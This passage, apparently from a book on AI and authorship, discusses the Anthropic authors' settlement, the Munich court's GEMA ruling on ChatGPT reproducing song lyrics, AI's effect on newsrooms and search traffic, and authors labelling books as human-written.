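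Judge William Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval later that month but put off his final ruling until the affected authors had received notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic settles landmark AI copyright lawsuit for at least $1.5 billion* (2025). The three authors who had sued said that the deal put all AI companies on notice that they "can't shortcut the law". But the judge had already found training on books to be fair use, which needs no permission under American law, as Willison (2025) explains in *Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion to authors in landmark AI settlement*. Anthropic's offence was to take the books from pirate libraries instead of buying a copy of each. Under this ruling, a rival that paid the shop price for every book would owe its author nothing more.

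German writers in particular could expect little from the settlement. It covers about 500,000 of the some seven million books that the pirate libraries held. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its publisher or author had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. ProLitteris, the Swiss society that collects royalties for authors and artists, told its members to expect nothing, but advised them to fill in the form if they found their book on the list.

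In November 2025 the regional court in Munich, Kreye's home town, went further. It ruled for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, and found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in answer to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models contain no stored texts, only patterns learned from the training data as a whole.

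This is partly true. Mattern and Wagner stress that a language model has no database of facts and that all its abilities lie in the weights of its connections. But those weights can still hold a text. If a lyric appears often enough in the training data, the model becomes almost certain to produce the right next token. With a probability of 0.999 at each step, a verse of 100 tokens comes out word for word about nine times in ten (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). With 0.9 at each step, it would happen about once in 38,000 attempts. The court decided that lyrics a user can recover in this way count as a copy inside the model. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis, does not cover such a copy.

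The ruling was a first-instance decision, open to appeal, and it helps most with works famous enough for a model to have memorized them. A reporter whose article appeared only once in the training data would find it much harder to prove a claim. Rights holders can also opt out of text and data mining under section 44b of the German Copyright Act. Kreye's publisher did so for *Der Geist aus der Maschine* in a note on the copyright page.

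### Newsrooms and writers

Some publishers saw early on that AI could save them money. In June 2023 Axel Springer told staff at the tabloid Bild that it would replace a range of editorial jobs with AI, according to DW (2023). Bild was also closing regional editions, so AI was hardly the only reason for the cuts. Two months earlier, Schneider had called ChatGPT a Trojan bomb that would devastate culture and science. The damage at Bild was more ordinary, with an employer using new software to save on wages.

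The more serious threat to newspapers may come from outside the newsroom, from the AI summaries that Google shows above some search results. The Pew Research Center followed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search link in 8 per cent of searches with a summary and 15 per cent of those without one. They clicked on a source in the summary itself only 1 per cent of the time. The summaries may not account for the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions that a few sentences can answer. The figures also cover all websites, not just news. Even so, newspapers that rely on advertising or need new subscribers depend on those visits. This is a new form of Brand's conflict, because the information is valuable enough for Google to summarise, but readers can get it without visiting the website of the people who gathered it.

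AI assistants don't always relay journalism to readers accurately. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the results of a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, most often with the sources. The test used the free versions available that spring, and current models would probably do better.

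German journalists are arguing about their own use of the tools. After one case caused outrage in June 2026, Leclere (2026) argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus* that software for detecting AI-written text is not a solution. She thinks that structural problems in journalism make AI tempting and that only structural changes will help. Simanowski raised a different worry in 2023. He argued that people find out what they think by writing, and that someone who leaves the writing to a machine becomes a reader again, even of the text that carries their name. He conceded that a chatbot can also sharpen a writer's thinking, and thought the danger was greatest where people have to write quickly, as in most newsrooms.

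Some authors have begun to advertise that they wrote their books themselves. The British novelist Sarah Hall asked for a "Human Written" label on her novel *Helm*, and the American Authors Guild certifies books as "Human Authored", as Perlentaucher noted in July 2025. Marie Schmidt, a literary critic at Kreye's newspaper, remarked that the difference between the two labels could make an interesting seminar.
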